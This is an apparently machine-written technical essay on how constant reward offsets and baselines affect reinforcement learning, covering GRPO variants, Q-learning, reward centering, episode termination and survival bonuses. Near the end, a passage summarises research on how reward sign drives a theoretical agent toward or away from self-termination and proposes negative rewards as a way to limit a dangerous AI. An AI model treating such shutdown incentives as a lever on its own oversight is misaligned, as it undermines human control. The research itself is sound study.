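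The leave-one-out method gives each answer a baseline equal to the average score of the others. The answers are independent samples, so this baseline satisfies the condition in the proof. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced in 2024, instead subtracts the average of the whole group. That average includes the answer's own score, which breaks the condition. This is harmless because, for a group of $G$ answers, subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out result, and the developer can absorb this factor into the step size.

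Suppose four answers have scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group mean is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. With a leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean of the other three scores, the advantages are 1 and −1/3. If the grader adds 10 to every score, the group mean rises to 10.25 and both sets of advantages stay the same.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, make this cancellation explicit by rewriting the gradient estimate, with leave-one-out baselines, as an average over all pairs of answers. The pair $i$ and $j$ contributes

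$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y_i) - \nabla\log\pi(y_j)\right](r_i - r_j)$$

where $y$ is an answer and $r$ its score. A common constant disappears from every difference $r_i - r_j$. With a fixed baseline, the offset cancels only on average and leaves its noise behind, as in the two-action example. A group baseline removes the constant from each individual update.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues also find that, as the group grows, the error of this estimate approaches that of an ideal method that uses the model's true expected score on each prompt. The extra error shrinks with the square of the group size, and DeepSeekMath used groups of 64. They also claim that no baseline based on the prompt alone does better in large groups, but they assume that an answer's score is uncorrelated with the squared size of its eligibility. Han and Hu doubt this assumption for language models, because eligibility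 grows with the length of an answer and length tends to be correlated with reward. They conclude that the mean may be far from the best baseline, though this affects only the noise in the estimate.

Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. In the example, the advantages become about 1.73 and −0.58. Scores of 20, 10, 10 and 10 would give the same advantages, so they no longer depend on the constant or on the size of the gap between right and wrong answers. Unlike subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division.

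When every answer in a group has the same score, the standard deviation is zero. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, follow the convention of setting every advantage in such a group to zero, so the prompt contributes no gradient whether the answers all scored 0 or all scored 10. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and the group has eight answers, about 43% of groups will contain only failures and contribute no gradient. Mishra and colleagues see a benefit in this, since training concentrates on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

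They also identify a problem with GRPO in tasks that give a reward at each of several turns. GRPO takes the total reward of the whole run and subtracts one average, estimated from the initial prompt. The advantage at a late turn then includes rewards the model has already collected, which they describe as a bias that grows with each turn. This biases the estimated advantage, but the baseline proof implies that it adds noise to the gradient without changing its expected value. Past rewards and the current state are already fixed when the model chooses its next action, so the error cannot depend on that action.

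### Comparing answers with a standard

Comparing an answer's reward with the group mean shows how the answer did relative to the others, but not whether it is good. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that GRPO can therefore reinforce a wrong answer because the rest of the group did worse. Garg, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to judge which of two solutions to a problem is correct. The model received 1 or 0.5 for favouring the correct solution, −1 for a tie or a mild preference for the wrong one, and −2 for a strong preference for the wrong one. In one example, the model mildly preferred the wrong solution and scored −1, but the group mean was −1.125, so this wrong judgement had an advantage of +0.125. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the outputs were failures with a positive advantage.

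Their proposal is to use the group mean as the baseline only when it is above a fixed threshold of correctness, and otherwise to use the threshold:

$$b = \max(\text{threshold},\ \text{group mean})$$

With a threshold of 0, the judgement in the example has an advantage of −1. A wrong answer can no longer have a positive advantage, but correct answers are still compared with one another once the group is good enough.

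The CoRPO model was slightly more accurate than the GRPO model on the subject it wasn't trained on, but less accurate on the subject it was trained on. After training on coding problems, it averaged 61.7% on mathematics, compared with 60.2% for GRPO, and 65.5% on coding, compared with 67.1%. After training on mathematics, it scored 47.2% on coding, compared with 47.0%, and 61.5% on mathematics, compared with 63.0%.

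It is debatable whether GRPO makes a mistake in these cases. If −1 really is better than −2, moving probability from the worse failure to the milder one raises the expected score, which is what the gradient should do. The objection is stronger when the scores are poorly calibrated and the difference between two failures means little. Garg and colleagues describe their change as a deliberate bias. It biases the expected gradient because an answer's own score can affect whether the threshold or the group mean applies. Taking the maximum of the threshold and the leave-one-out mean would avoid that bias and still give every wrong answer a negative advantage.

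A fixed threshold also makes the constant matter again. Suppose a group contains seven scores of −1 and one of −2, with a mean of −1.125. Under CoRPO with a threshold of 0, all eight advantages are negative. If the developer adds 2 to every score but leaves the threshold at 0, the mean becomes 0.875, which is above the threshold, so the seven milder failures again have an advantage of +0.125. To preserve the correction, the developer would have to raise the threshold by 2 as well.

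### Differences in pay

Performance pay also motivates workers through the difference between the pay for success and the pay for failure. In the earlier limited-liability example, paying 2.5 for success and 0 for failure gave the worker the same incentive as paying 1.5 and −1, but left the worker a surplus of 1 instead of zero. A worker with an outside option of 0.5 would accept the first contract and refuse the second.

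If a grader added the same constant to every score in a group of answers, GRPO would compute the same update. Base pay matters to a worker because it helps persuade them to take the job, but the policy-gradient update has no corresponding step. The training program computes the update from answers the model has already produced, and no term in the formula compares their scores with what the model would get by declining the prompt.

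## How a constant alters learning when the best policy stays the same

In the linear contract, the worker knows the pay for every level of effort before choosing one, so base pay cancels out of the comparison. A reinforcement learner has evidence only about the actions it has tried. A positive constant makes those actions look better than the untried ones, so the learner may keep repeating whichever it picked first. A negative constant pushes the learner towards untried actions. Either constant can therefore change which policy the developer has when training stops, even though the best policy stays the same in the tasks considered here.

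### Early luck

The earlier program chooses between a better action with a reward of 1 and a worse one with a reward of 0, starting from even odds. With 10 added to both rewards and a step size of 1, a first trial of the worse action lowers the parameter $w$ by 5, and the probability of the better action falls from 50% to 0.7%. Every further trial of the worse action earns 10 and lowers that probability a little more. In half the runs that begin this way, the program goes about 15,000 trials or longer before it tries the better action again. When it does, the reward of 11 raises $w$ by about 11 and reverses most of the decline in one step. The expected update raises $w$ at every stage, but it averages over rare, large corrections that may not occur in a single run for a very long time.

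With no offset, the unlucky first trial changes nothing, because its reward is 0. With an offset of −10, the program becomes less likely to repeat whatever action it has just tried. One trial of the better action cuts that action's probability to 1.1%. The trials of the worse action that follow each earn −10, which raises the better action's probability again. Such a program tends to keep switching and can be slow to settle.

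The step size matters as much as the offset. If the step size is a tenth as large, the program still has a 38% chance of choosing the better action after an offset of 10 and an unlucky first trial, so it will soon try that action again. A developer can make a large offset less dangerous by reducing the step size, but the program will learn more slowly.

### Baselines with the same noise

An offset of 10 also makes the gradient estimate much noisier, so the example doesn't show whether the noise or the sign of the updates does the harm. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, separated the two. They mostly used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action tried, so that rare actions produce large updates:

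$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\frac{r - b}{\pi(a)}$$

In their simplest experiment, two actions have rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline is −1, which is equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The program settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of trials, from the smallest step size to the largest.

Some of these runs would never recover, however long they lasted. Each trial of the worse action lowers the parameter by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of the better action shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. Those probabilities add up to a finite total, which leaves a positive chance that the better action never comes up. With a step size of 1 and even odds at the start, the chance of picking the worse action forever is about 41%. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the parameter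 falls by smaller amounts as the better action becomes rarer. The probabilities then add up to an infinite total, so the better action eventually comes up again, though it may take 15,000 trials.

Chung and colleagues held the noise constant by using the fact that the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline. If $b^*$ is the baseline with the least variance, then $b^* + ½$ and $b^* - ½$ are equally noisy. They ran each of these two baselines fifteen times on a problem with three actions, whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy picked the worst action 88% of the time and the best one 0.6% of the time.

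With the lower baseline, the runs quickly committed to a single action, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs ended at the best action, though some took longer. Some runs with $b^*$, the least noisy baseline, also ended at 0.7. This baseline can lie below 0.7, and then trying the second-best action makes that action more likely to be chosen again. Chung and colleagues prove that in some three-action problem this baseline fails with positive probability, while a noisier one succeeds with probability 1.

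Raising the baseline further isn't always safer. For two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, convergence to the better action is proven when the baseline is within 1 of $b^*$. If the baseline is more than 1 below $b^*$, the program may permanently settle on the worse action. If it is 1 or more above, the proof shows only that the parameter will at some point exceed any given level, after which it might fall back.

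Mei and colleagues, in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), studied the most common baseline, the policy's expected reward. With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural policy gradient has a positive chance of never finding the best action. With this baseline and a suitable step size, it finds the best action with probability 1, and the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The variance of the gradient estimate is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance can't explain the improvement.

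They argue that the baseline makes the updates less aggressive. An action that earns less than average loses probability when the program tries it, so repeatedly trying poor actions no longer makes them more likely. No action's probability falls faster than $1/t$, and since $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ grows without limit, the program tries every action infinitely often. If each action always gives the same reward, observed without noise, no update lowers the expected reward. With noisy rewards, an update can lower it, because a good action can have an unlucky result and lose probability. The step size must then shrink to keep progress positive on average.

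An average-reward baseline also cancels any constant offset, so the offset causes problems when the baseline doesn't move with the rewards. Most of this theory concerns a few actions in a single state, but Chung and colleagues found similar effects in tasks with several steps, where two sets of equally noisy baselines led to significantly different performance.

### Baselines of 0 and 1 in language models

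Suppose a grader scores a language model's correct answers as 1 and its wrong answers as 0. With a fixed baseline of 0, only correct answers produce updates, which make those answers more likely, while with a baseline of 1, only wrong answers produce updates, which make them less likely. The baseline proof implies that the expected gradient is the same in both cases.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, reported that training on wrong answers alone works surprisingly well. They also used a weighted version of REINFORCE, which *AGPO* (2026) describes as giving $+\lambda$ for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. These scores are a constant baseline in another form. If $r$ is the original score of 0 or 1, the new score is

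$$(1+\lambda)\left(r - \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives a baseline of ½, and $\lambda = 0$ gives a baseline of 1. Changing $\lambda$ therefore affects only the baseline and the step size.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found much less difference. They replaced the group mean in GRPO with a constant of 0 or 1 and trained on either 8 or 1,024 questions from physics, chemistry and biology. With both dataset sizes, both constants gave accuracy close to that of standard GRPO, and training rewards levelled off similarly.

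The two papers may not contradict each other, because they emphasise different measures. Rahman and colleagues measured Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. They note that Zhu and colleagues trained on mathematics and found gains mainly in Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Pass@k depends on how varied the answers are. Making correct answers more likely concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds, whereas making wrong answers less likely spreads probability over everything else. Spreading probability this way could raise Pass@k without much effect on Pass@1. The contrast resembles the difference between low and high baselines in the three-action experiment.

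Averaging is another likely reason for the similar results. In the experiments on two and three actions, each update used a single trial. Rahman and colleagues trained on batches of 64 prompts with several answers to each, so their updates were less random and each run followed the expected gradient more closely. For this reason, they predicted that learning would be similar with a large batch.

It may also have helped to keep only questions that the model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. On harder questions, many groups contain only failures. The model learns nothing from these groups with a baseline of 0, while a baseline of 1 makes every answer in them less likely. On easy questions, many groups contain only successes, and the model learns nothing from them with a baseline of 1, while a baseline of 0 makes every answer in them more likely.

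Finally, Rahman and colleagues suggest that clipping may explain part of the difference. GRPO compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability when the model generated the answer. If the advantage is positive, the update stops once this ratio rises above an upper limit, and if the advantage is negative, once it falls below a lower limit. Moving the baseline changes the sign of some advantages and so changes which updates the limits cut off. The expected gradients can then differ. Rahman and colleagues made only one update with each set of answers, so the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. Their result supports the baseline proof under the conditions it requires, but they leave open whether clipping caused the gains in the earlier work. Testing this would require measuring Pass@k on the same mathematics problems with both baselines, with and without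 clipping.

### Collapse without a baseline

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, report a much worse outcome. They wanted language models to keep their safety training when someone later trains them on another task. Their method, a modification of GRPO called FRPO, gives extra weight to low-scoring answers by maximising

$$-\lambda \log E\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

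where a smaller $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in weighted REINFORCE) means more weight on bad outcomes. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the gradient of this expression. But the gradient contains a constant of its own. In place of the advantage $A_i$, each answer has the coefficient

$$-\lambda\,\frac{e^{-A_i/\lambda}}{\text{average of } e^{-A_j/\lambda} \text{ over the group}}$$

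This is always negative, and its average is exactly $-\lambda$.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$, the value they mostly used, and two answers have advantages of 0.07 and −0.07, in line with the spread of rewards near the end of their safety training. The coefficients are −0.13 and −0.27, so the update makes both answers less likely. Adding $\lambda$ back as a baseline changes the coefficients to +0.07 and −0.07, almost the same as in GRPO.

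When Sabbaghi and colleagues left out the baseline, the model's choice of tokens became random, its responses turned to gibberish, and its helpfulness score collapsed. They attribute this to high variance and to every answer having a negative coefficient. Each update moves probability from the tokens the model has just produced to all the others, most of which make no sense in context.

A baseline of 1 in GRPO also produces only negative updates, yet Rahman and colleagues saw no collapse. One difference is the size of the constant relative to the spread of the rewards. In the FRPO example, the constant of 0.2 is nearly three times the spread of 0.07, and it stays at 0.2 however good the model becomes. With a baseline of 1, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly has an average coefficient of −0.1 and a spread of 0.3, and the constant shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. FRPO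 also limits how far the probability ratio can rise during an update, but not how far it can fall. The collapse shows that a constant can ruin training in a large model, but it happened under an unusual objective, not standard GRPO.

### When the data come from another policy

When the data come from another policy and the developer makes no correction, a constant changes the expected update as well as the noise. In the two-action program, let $p$ be the probability of the better action under the current policy and $\mu$ its share of the data. A constant $c$ then adds

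$$c\left[\mu(1-p) - (1-\mu)p\right] = c(\mu - p)$$

to the average update. The term is zero when the data match the policy. Otherwise, a positive constant pulls the policy towards the data and a negative one pushes it away.

If the policy is evenly split and 90% of the data are trials of the better action, the average update is $0.45 + 0.4c$. A positive constant speeds up learning because it makes the program copy the data, which are mostly trials of the better action. A constant of −2 makes the update −0.35, and the program learns to avoid the better action because that action appears so often in the data. If only 10% of the data are trials of the better action, the update is $0.05 - 0.4c$, and any constant above 0.125 makes the worse action more likely.

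For a language model, the extra term is the same as the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues used this in 2025 in a method called asymmetric REINFORCE, or AsymRE. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as lowering the baseline below the group mean by a constant, so that training gives more weight to successes than to failures. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the baseline is 0.1 below the mean, the advantages are 0.85 and three of −0.15. These add up to 0.4 instead of zero, which leaves a small net push towards the four answers as a group.

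The argument for this shift is that the current policy may learn little from an old policy's failures, since it might no longer make the same mistakes. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that the imitation term keeps the policy from moving far from the answers in the data, to regions where reward estimates are unreliable. Both explanations depend on the data coming from a reasonably good policy, usually a slightly older version of the same model.

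AsymRE had mixed results in an outside comparison. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, reports average accuracy of 48.4% for AsymRE and 46.4% for GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks in one off-policy setting. AsymRE did better on four of them, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%). It did worse on the three competition sets, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, scoring 14.2% against 18.5% on the last.

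Even a group mean doesn't fully protect training with old data. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but the training loss multiplies each one by the log-probability of the answer under the current model. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that when the model has changed since it generated the answers, the log-probabilities of good and bad answers can differ greatly in size. The upward and downward pushes then don't balance, and training can become unstable.

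Data from another policy can also prevent lock-in. Chung and colleagues trace the failures of the natural policy gradient to a cycle in which a bad update leads to worse samples, which lead to another bad update. They prove that the method converges if the program samples every action with a large enough probability at each step and corrects for the difference between the sampling policy and the policy being learned.

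### Starting estimates that are too low or too high

Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate values and choose actions by comparing the estimates. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, it changes the estimate in proportion to the error

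$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

In a continuing task, adding $c$ to every reward raises every true value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, but the estimates usually start near zero whatever the rewards are. Suppose one agent learns from the original rewards with estimates $Q$, and another learns from the shifted rewards with estimates $Q' = Q + c/(1-\gamma)$. The second agent's error is

$$r + c + \gamma \max Q' - Q' = r + \gamma \max Q - Q$$

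because the added constants cancel. The two agents make the same updates and, given the same random numbers, the same choices. So adding $c$ and starting the estimates at zero is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting every estimate at $-c/(1-\gamma)$. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that means starting at −100.

An agent faces a task with one state, two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and a discount factor of 0.9. It starts with both estimates at 0, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and breaks ties at random. If the developer adds 1 to both rewards and the agent happens to try the worse action first, it receives 1, its estimate for that action rises above 0, and it never tries the other. That estimate climbs to 10, while the estimate for the better action, whose true value is now 20, stays at 0. If the developer instead subtracts 2 from both original rewards,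 the same first choice earns −2 and its estimate falls below 0, so the agent tries the better action next.

Agents usually take some actions at random, so they would eventually escape the first case. But the direction of the effect is the same as in policy-gradient methods: a positive constant favours actions the agent has already tried, and a negative one favours actions it hasn't tried.

In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) extended this idea to neural networks, where the equivalence is only approximate because changing one estimate also changes others. They describe learning with a positive shift as conservative and with a negative shift as optimistic.

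Conservatism is useful when an agent must learn from a fixed set of records, because a network may greatly overestimate an action that appears nowhere in the data, and the agent can't try the action to correct the error. A positive shift makes the true values higher than the untrained estimates, so unfamiliar actions look poor. In experiments with two standard algorithms for this setting, BCQ and CQL, Sun and colleagues found that a positive shift improved performance and a negative shift reduced it.

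For agents that can explore, they trained three value networks on the same experience, adding 0.5 to the rewards for one, subtracting 0.5 for another and leaving the rewards for the third unchanged. At each update, the algorithm picked one of the networks at random to improve the policy. This method beat TD3, the algorithm they built on, in all five simulated robot tasks. In most of them, it also beat two versions of TD3 that used several networks without the shifts.

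A constant can also stop a method for encouraging exploration from working. Random network distillation pays the agent a bonus in unfamiliar situations. At the start of training everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus is close to 1 everywhere and acts like a positive constant. When Sun and colleagues added this bonus to a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, the agent did worse than with no bonus. When they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive, the agent did better than with no bonus.

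Sun and colleagues also found that subtracting 0.5 from every reward, without a bonus, helped on their five exploration tasks, MountainCar and four grid mazes. These results are harder to interpret because the tasks end when the agent reaches the goal, so a negative shift may encourage the agent to finish quickly as well as to explore. They give no theory for choosing the size of the shift.

### Reward centering

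Optimistic estimates eventually fall to their true values, but a large constant can make this take a long time. Any nonzero average reward has the same effect, even if nobody added an offset deliberately. Naik and colleagues describe three states visited in a cycle, with a reward of 3 for one of the moves and 0 for the other two, so the average reward is 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the states' values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so an error of 2% in one estimate can hide the differences between them. Subtracting the average reward from every reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

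During learning, reward centering keeps an estimate $\bar{R}$ of the average reward and subtracts it from the reward at each step. Naik and colleagues tested it on a queueing task with four levels of job priority. The agent earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job, depending on its priority, and 0 for rejecting it. An accepted job occupies a server for a while, so the agent should sometimes reject a low-priority job to keep a server free.

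Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently when −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 was added to every reward in the task, although the best policy was the same in all five versions. With centering, the learning curves were similar. The table gives the typical size of the estimates at the end of training on the original rewards.

| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 4.8 | 26.6 | 268 | 1,434 |
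| Q-learning with centering | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Without centering, the estimates grew about tenfold when the discount factor rose from 0.9 to 0.99, as expected from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Another tenfold increase would have brought them to about 2,700 at 0.999, but they reached only 1,434. This suggests that the agent was still learning the constant when training stopped. It also performed worse at 0.999, whereas the agent with centering did as well as before. Naik and colleagues saw similar patterns when an agent moved a puck to a target, balanced a pendulum and caught falling fruit.

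If the estimate of the average reward is wrong by $k$, centering leaves an offset of size $k/(1-\gamma)$ in every value. In one test on a row of seven states, Naik and colleagues evaluated a policy with an average reward of 0.25 using data from a policy that moved more often towards the higher reward. A simple running average settled at about 0.5, which leaves an offset of 25 at $\gamma = 0.99$. They instead adjusted the estimate, $\bar{R}$, using the same error that updates the values, weighted by how likely the evaluated policy was to take each action, which brought it much closer to 0.25. They recommend centering only for continuing tasks, since subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy when episodes end.

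## Why a per-step constant matters when the agent can end the episode

Reward centering leaves the best policy unchanged in a continuing task because every policy receives the same constant at every step, forever. In an episodic task, an agent that can affect the length of the episode also affects how much of the constant it collects in total, so the constant can change whether and when the agent should end the episode.

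### The exit charge

Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps and the developer adds $c$ to every reward. Without discounting, the return rises by $cT$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it rises by

$$c + \gamma c + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant adds 4.90 to the return of a 5-step episode and 18.21 to that of a 20-step episode. Discounting changes the extra term in the policy gradient from $c\,\nabla E[T]$ to $c\,\nabla E[(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)]$, which uses the expected discounted length instead of the expected length.

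The same amount can be split into two parts:

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is equivalent to giving every episode a fixed sum of $c/(1-\gamma)$ and applying a penalty of the same size when the episode ends. The fixed sum is the same for every policy, so only the penalty can affect the choice of policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 1 to every reward thus ranks policies in the same way as leaving the rewards alone and subtracting 100 at the end of the episode. Discounting makes a later penalty smaller, so a positive constant favours long episodes. A negative constant turns the penalty into a bonus, which is worth more the sooner it arrives. In a continuing task the episode never ends, so only the fixed sum remains.

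Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes the agent's incentive to end the episode, because the terminal state is still worth zero while the value of every other state shifts. If the agent kept receiving $c$ forever after the episode ended, those rewards would be worth $c/(1-\gamma)$ at termination and would exactly cancel this effect.

In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask for an example of how adding a constant to every reward affects an episodic task. One example is a maze with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Adding 0.5 makes the reward −0.5 per step, and the quickest way out is still the best. Adding 1 makes every reward zero, so the agent gains nothing by taking a shorter route or by leaving at all. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is to stay in the maze forever.

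How strongly the constant affects learning also depends on how long episodes already are. Suppose the agent ends the episode with the same probability $q$ at every step, so that the expected length is $1/q$, and a single parameter $w$ sets $q = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. As $w$ rises, the expected length falls at a rate of $(1-q)/q$, which is 1 when $q$ is 0.5, 9 when $q$ is 0.1 and 99 when $q$ is 0.01. A positive constant therefore pushes harder towards longer episodes as they lengthen, so a policy that has begun to stall tends to stall for longer. A negative constant pushes towards shorter episodes, and this push weakens as they shorten.

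### Quitting, finishing quickly and finishing slowly

An agent in a task without discounting has three options. It can quit in 1 step for a total reward of 0, finish in 2 steps for 10, or finish in 10 steps for 12. With a per-step constant $c$, the returns are $c$, $10 + 2c$ and $12 + 10c$.

| Constant $c$ | Quit | Quick finish | Slow finish | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −12 | −14 | −108 | Quit |
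| −1 | −1 | 8 | 2 | Quick finish |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | Slow finish |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 22 | Slow finish |

The slow finish earns 2 more than the quick one but takes 8 more steps, which is 0.25 per extra step, so the slow finish is best when $c$ is above −0.25. The quick finish earns 10 more than quitting and takes one more step, so it is best when $c$ is between −10 and −0.25, and quitting is best when $c$ is below −10. If the task also let the agent wander forever without reward, any positive constant would make wandering the best option.

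Discounting favours early rewards, so a smaller per-step penalty can make the quick finish better. If the agent receives the reward of 10 or 12 on its last step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a penalty of 0.15 per step is enough. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.977, the quick finish is better even without a penalty.

A developer may want this effect. If a robot's time is expensive, subtracting 0.5 per step means that 2 extra points no longer justify 8 extra steps. But a developer who adds or subtracts a constant for some other reason, such as keeping rewards positive, can change the best policy by accident.

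A group baseline doesn't stop a per-step constant from changing which behavior training favors. Suppose a training group contains a quick finish of 2 steps and a slow finish of 10 steps. With no constant, their returns are 10 and 12, the mean is 11, and the advantages are −1 and +1. With a constant $c = -0.5$ added at each step, the returns are 9 and 7, the mean is 8, and the advantages are +1 and −1, so training now makes the quick finish more likely. Subtracting the mean would fully remove a constant added once per episode, but it removes only $c$ times the average length when the constant is added at every step. Each advantage still contains $c$ times the difference between that episode's length and the average.

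A fixed episode length restores the original ranking. Suppose every episode lasts 10 steps, and the agent waits out the remaining steps after quitting or finishing while still receiving the constant. The three returns are then $10c$, $10 + 10c$ and $12 + 10c$. At $c = -0.5$ they are −5, 5 and 7, and the advantages of the two finishes are again −1 and +1. If the developer stopped adding the constant once the agent had finished, the waiting steps would not change the returns, and the quick finish would still have the highest return.

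### Death in a theoretical agent

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied how the sign of the reward affects AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run. AIXI predicts its next observation with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, meaning that the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

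"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that a value-maximising agent in an environment where it can die behaves as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of zero. Nobody has to specify that zero, because the formula for expected value has no terms for what happens after death, and a sum with no terms is zero.

Two theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its environment and always has at least one action with a nonzero value. If rewards are never negative, an action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0 and some other action has a positive value, so the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses death, which still has a value of 0, whenever it can. Shifting rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome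 to the best, even though the differences between rewards stay the same.

These theorems don't cover rewards of mixed sign. The same argument applies, but the answer depends on the task. The agent should end the episode if the best way of continuing has a negative value, and a small negative constant may leave that value positive.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could limit a dangerous AI system, because the system would shut itself down once it became able to. They also point out that such a system would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

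When the agent doesn't know its environment, survival can also mislead it. AIXI can't observe its own death and learn from it, so each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the risk was never there. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the developer restarts the task after each ending, and the learning algorithm keeps updating the same policy with data from the episodes that ended badly.

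### Survival bonuses in simulated walking

Developers of simulated robots often deliberately add a positive constant, or survival bonus, to the reward at each step. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested how large this bonus should be on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged character. The character earns reward for moving forward and loses some for effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. An episode ends when the character falls or after 1,000 steps. Reda and colleagues trained it with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, averaged ten runs for each experiment, and tested every policy without the bonus to make the scores comparable.

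The default bonus of 1 gave the best results. Without a bonus, the character learned to fall forward, which earns a little reward for forward speed before the episode ends. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance and never took a step.

The discount factor in these experiments was 0.99, so a character that fell lost future bonuses worth 100 with a bonus of 1 and 500 with a bonus of 5, much as a dismissed worker loses all future salary. But a character that walks without falling collects the same bonus as one that stands still and also earns reward for moving, so the bonus of 5 doesn't make standing the best policy. The character probably stands still because early attempts at walking usually end in a fall, and the larger loss discourages it from continuing to try until it succeeds. Reda and colleagues describe both falling forward and standing still as local optima, policies that small changes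 can't improve.

This trap was easier to fall into when the policy chose target joint angles instead of forces, because a constant set of targets was enough to hold a standing pose and collect the bonus. Of the test characters, Walker2D was affected most. Reda and colleagues avoided the problem by first training it from a wider range of starting positions.

Their experiments also show that results depend on which endings are given a value of zero. The 1,000-step limit exists for the developer's convenience, and the character could have carried on. If the algorithm treats the limit as a real ending, it leaves out all the reward that would have followed, including 100 from the bonus alone when the survival bonus is 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Reda and colleagues instead kept the estimated value of the next state when time ran out, and set it to zero only after a fall. This significantly improved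 the results, especially for two characters that often reached the limit.

A simpler system shows the effect of combining penalties with early endings. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) balanced a pendulum using a controller with only one adjustable number, $\theta$, so they could plot the result for every setting. The penalty at each step was the square of the pendulum's angle plus the square of the force applied. The best setting was about −0.1, but there was also a false optimum near 0, where the controller does nothing and lets the pendulum hang down.

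Ending the episode when the pendulum tipped too far created another false optimum, at $\theta = 0.5$. With this setting, the controller pushes the pendulum over the limit, which avoids all later costs. Adding a bonus for every step before termination removed this optimum, as did replacing each cost $x$ with a reward of $e^{-x}$, which is always positive. But that replacement changes more than the constant, and it slowed the search for a solution when Hämäläinen and colleagues planned sequences of movements.

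### Imitation learners that stay too long or leave too early

A developer can introduce a per-step constant without noticing. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert, and the agent's reward is calculated from $D$. Two common formulas are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative. Both give more reward for steps that look like the expert's, but the first also favours long episodes and the second favours short ones.

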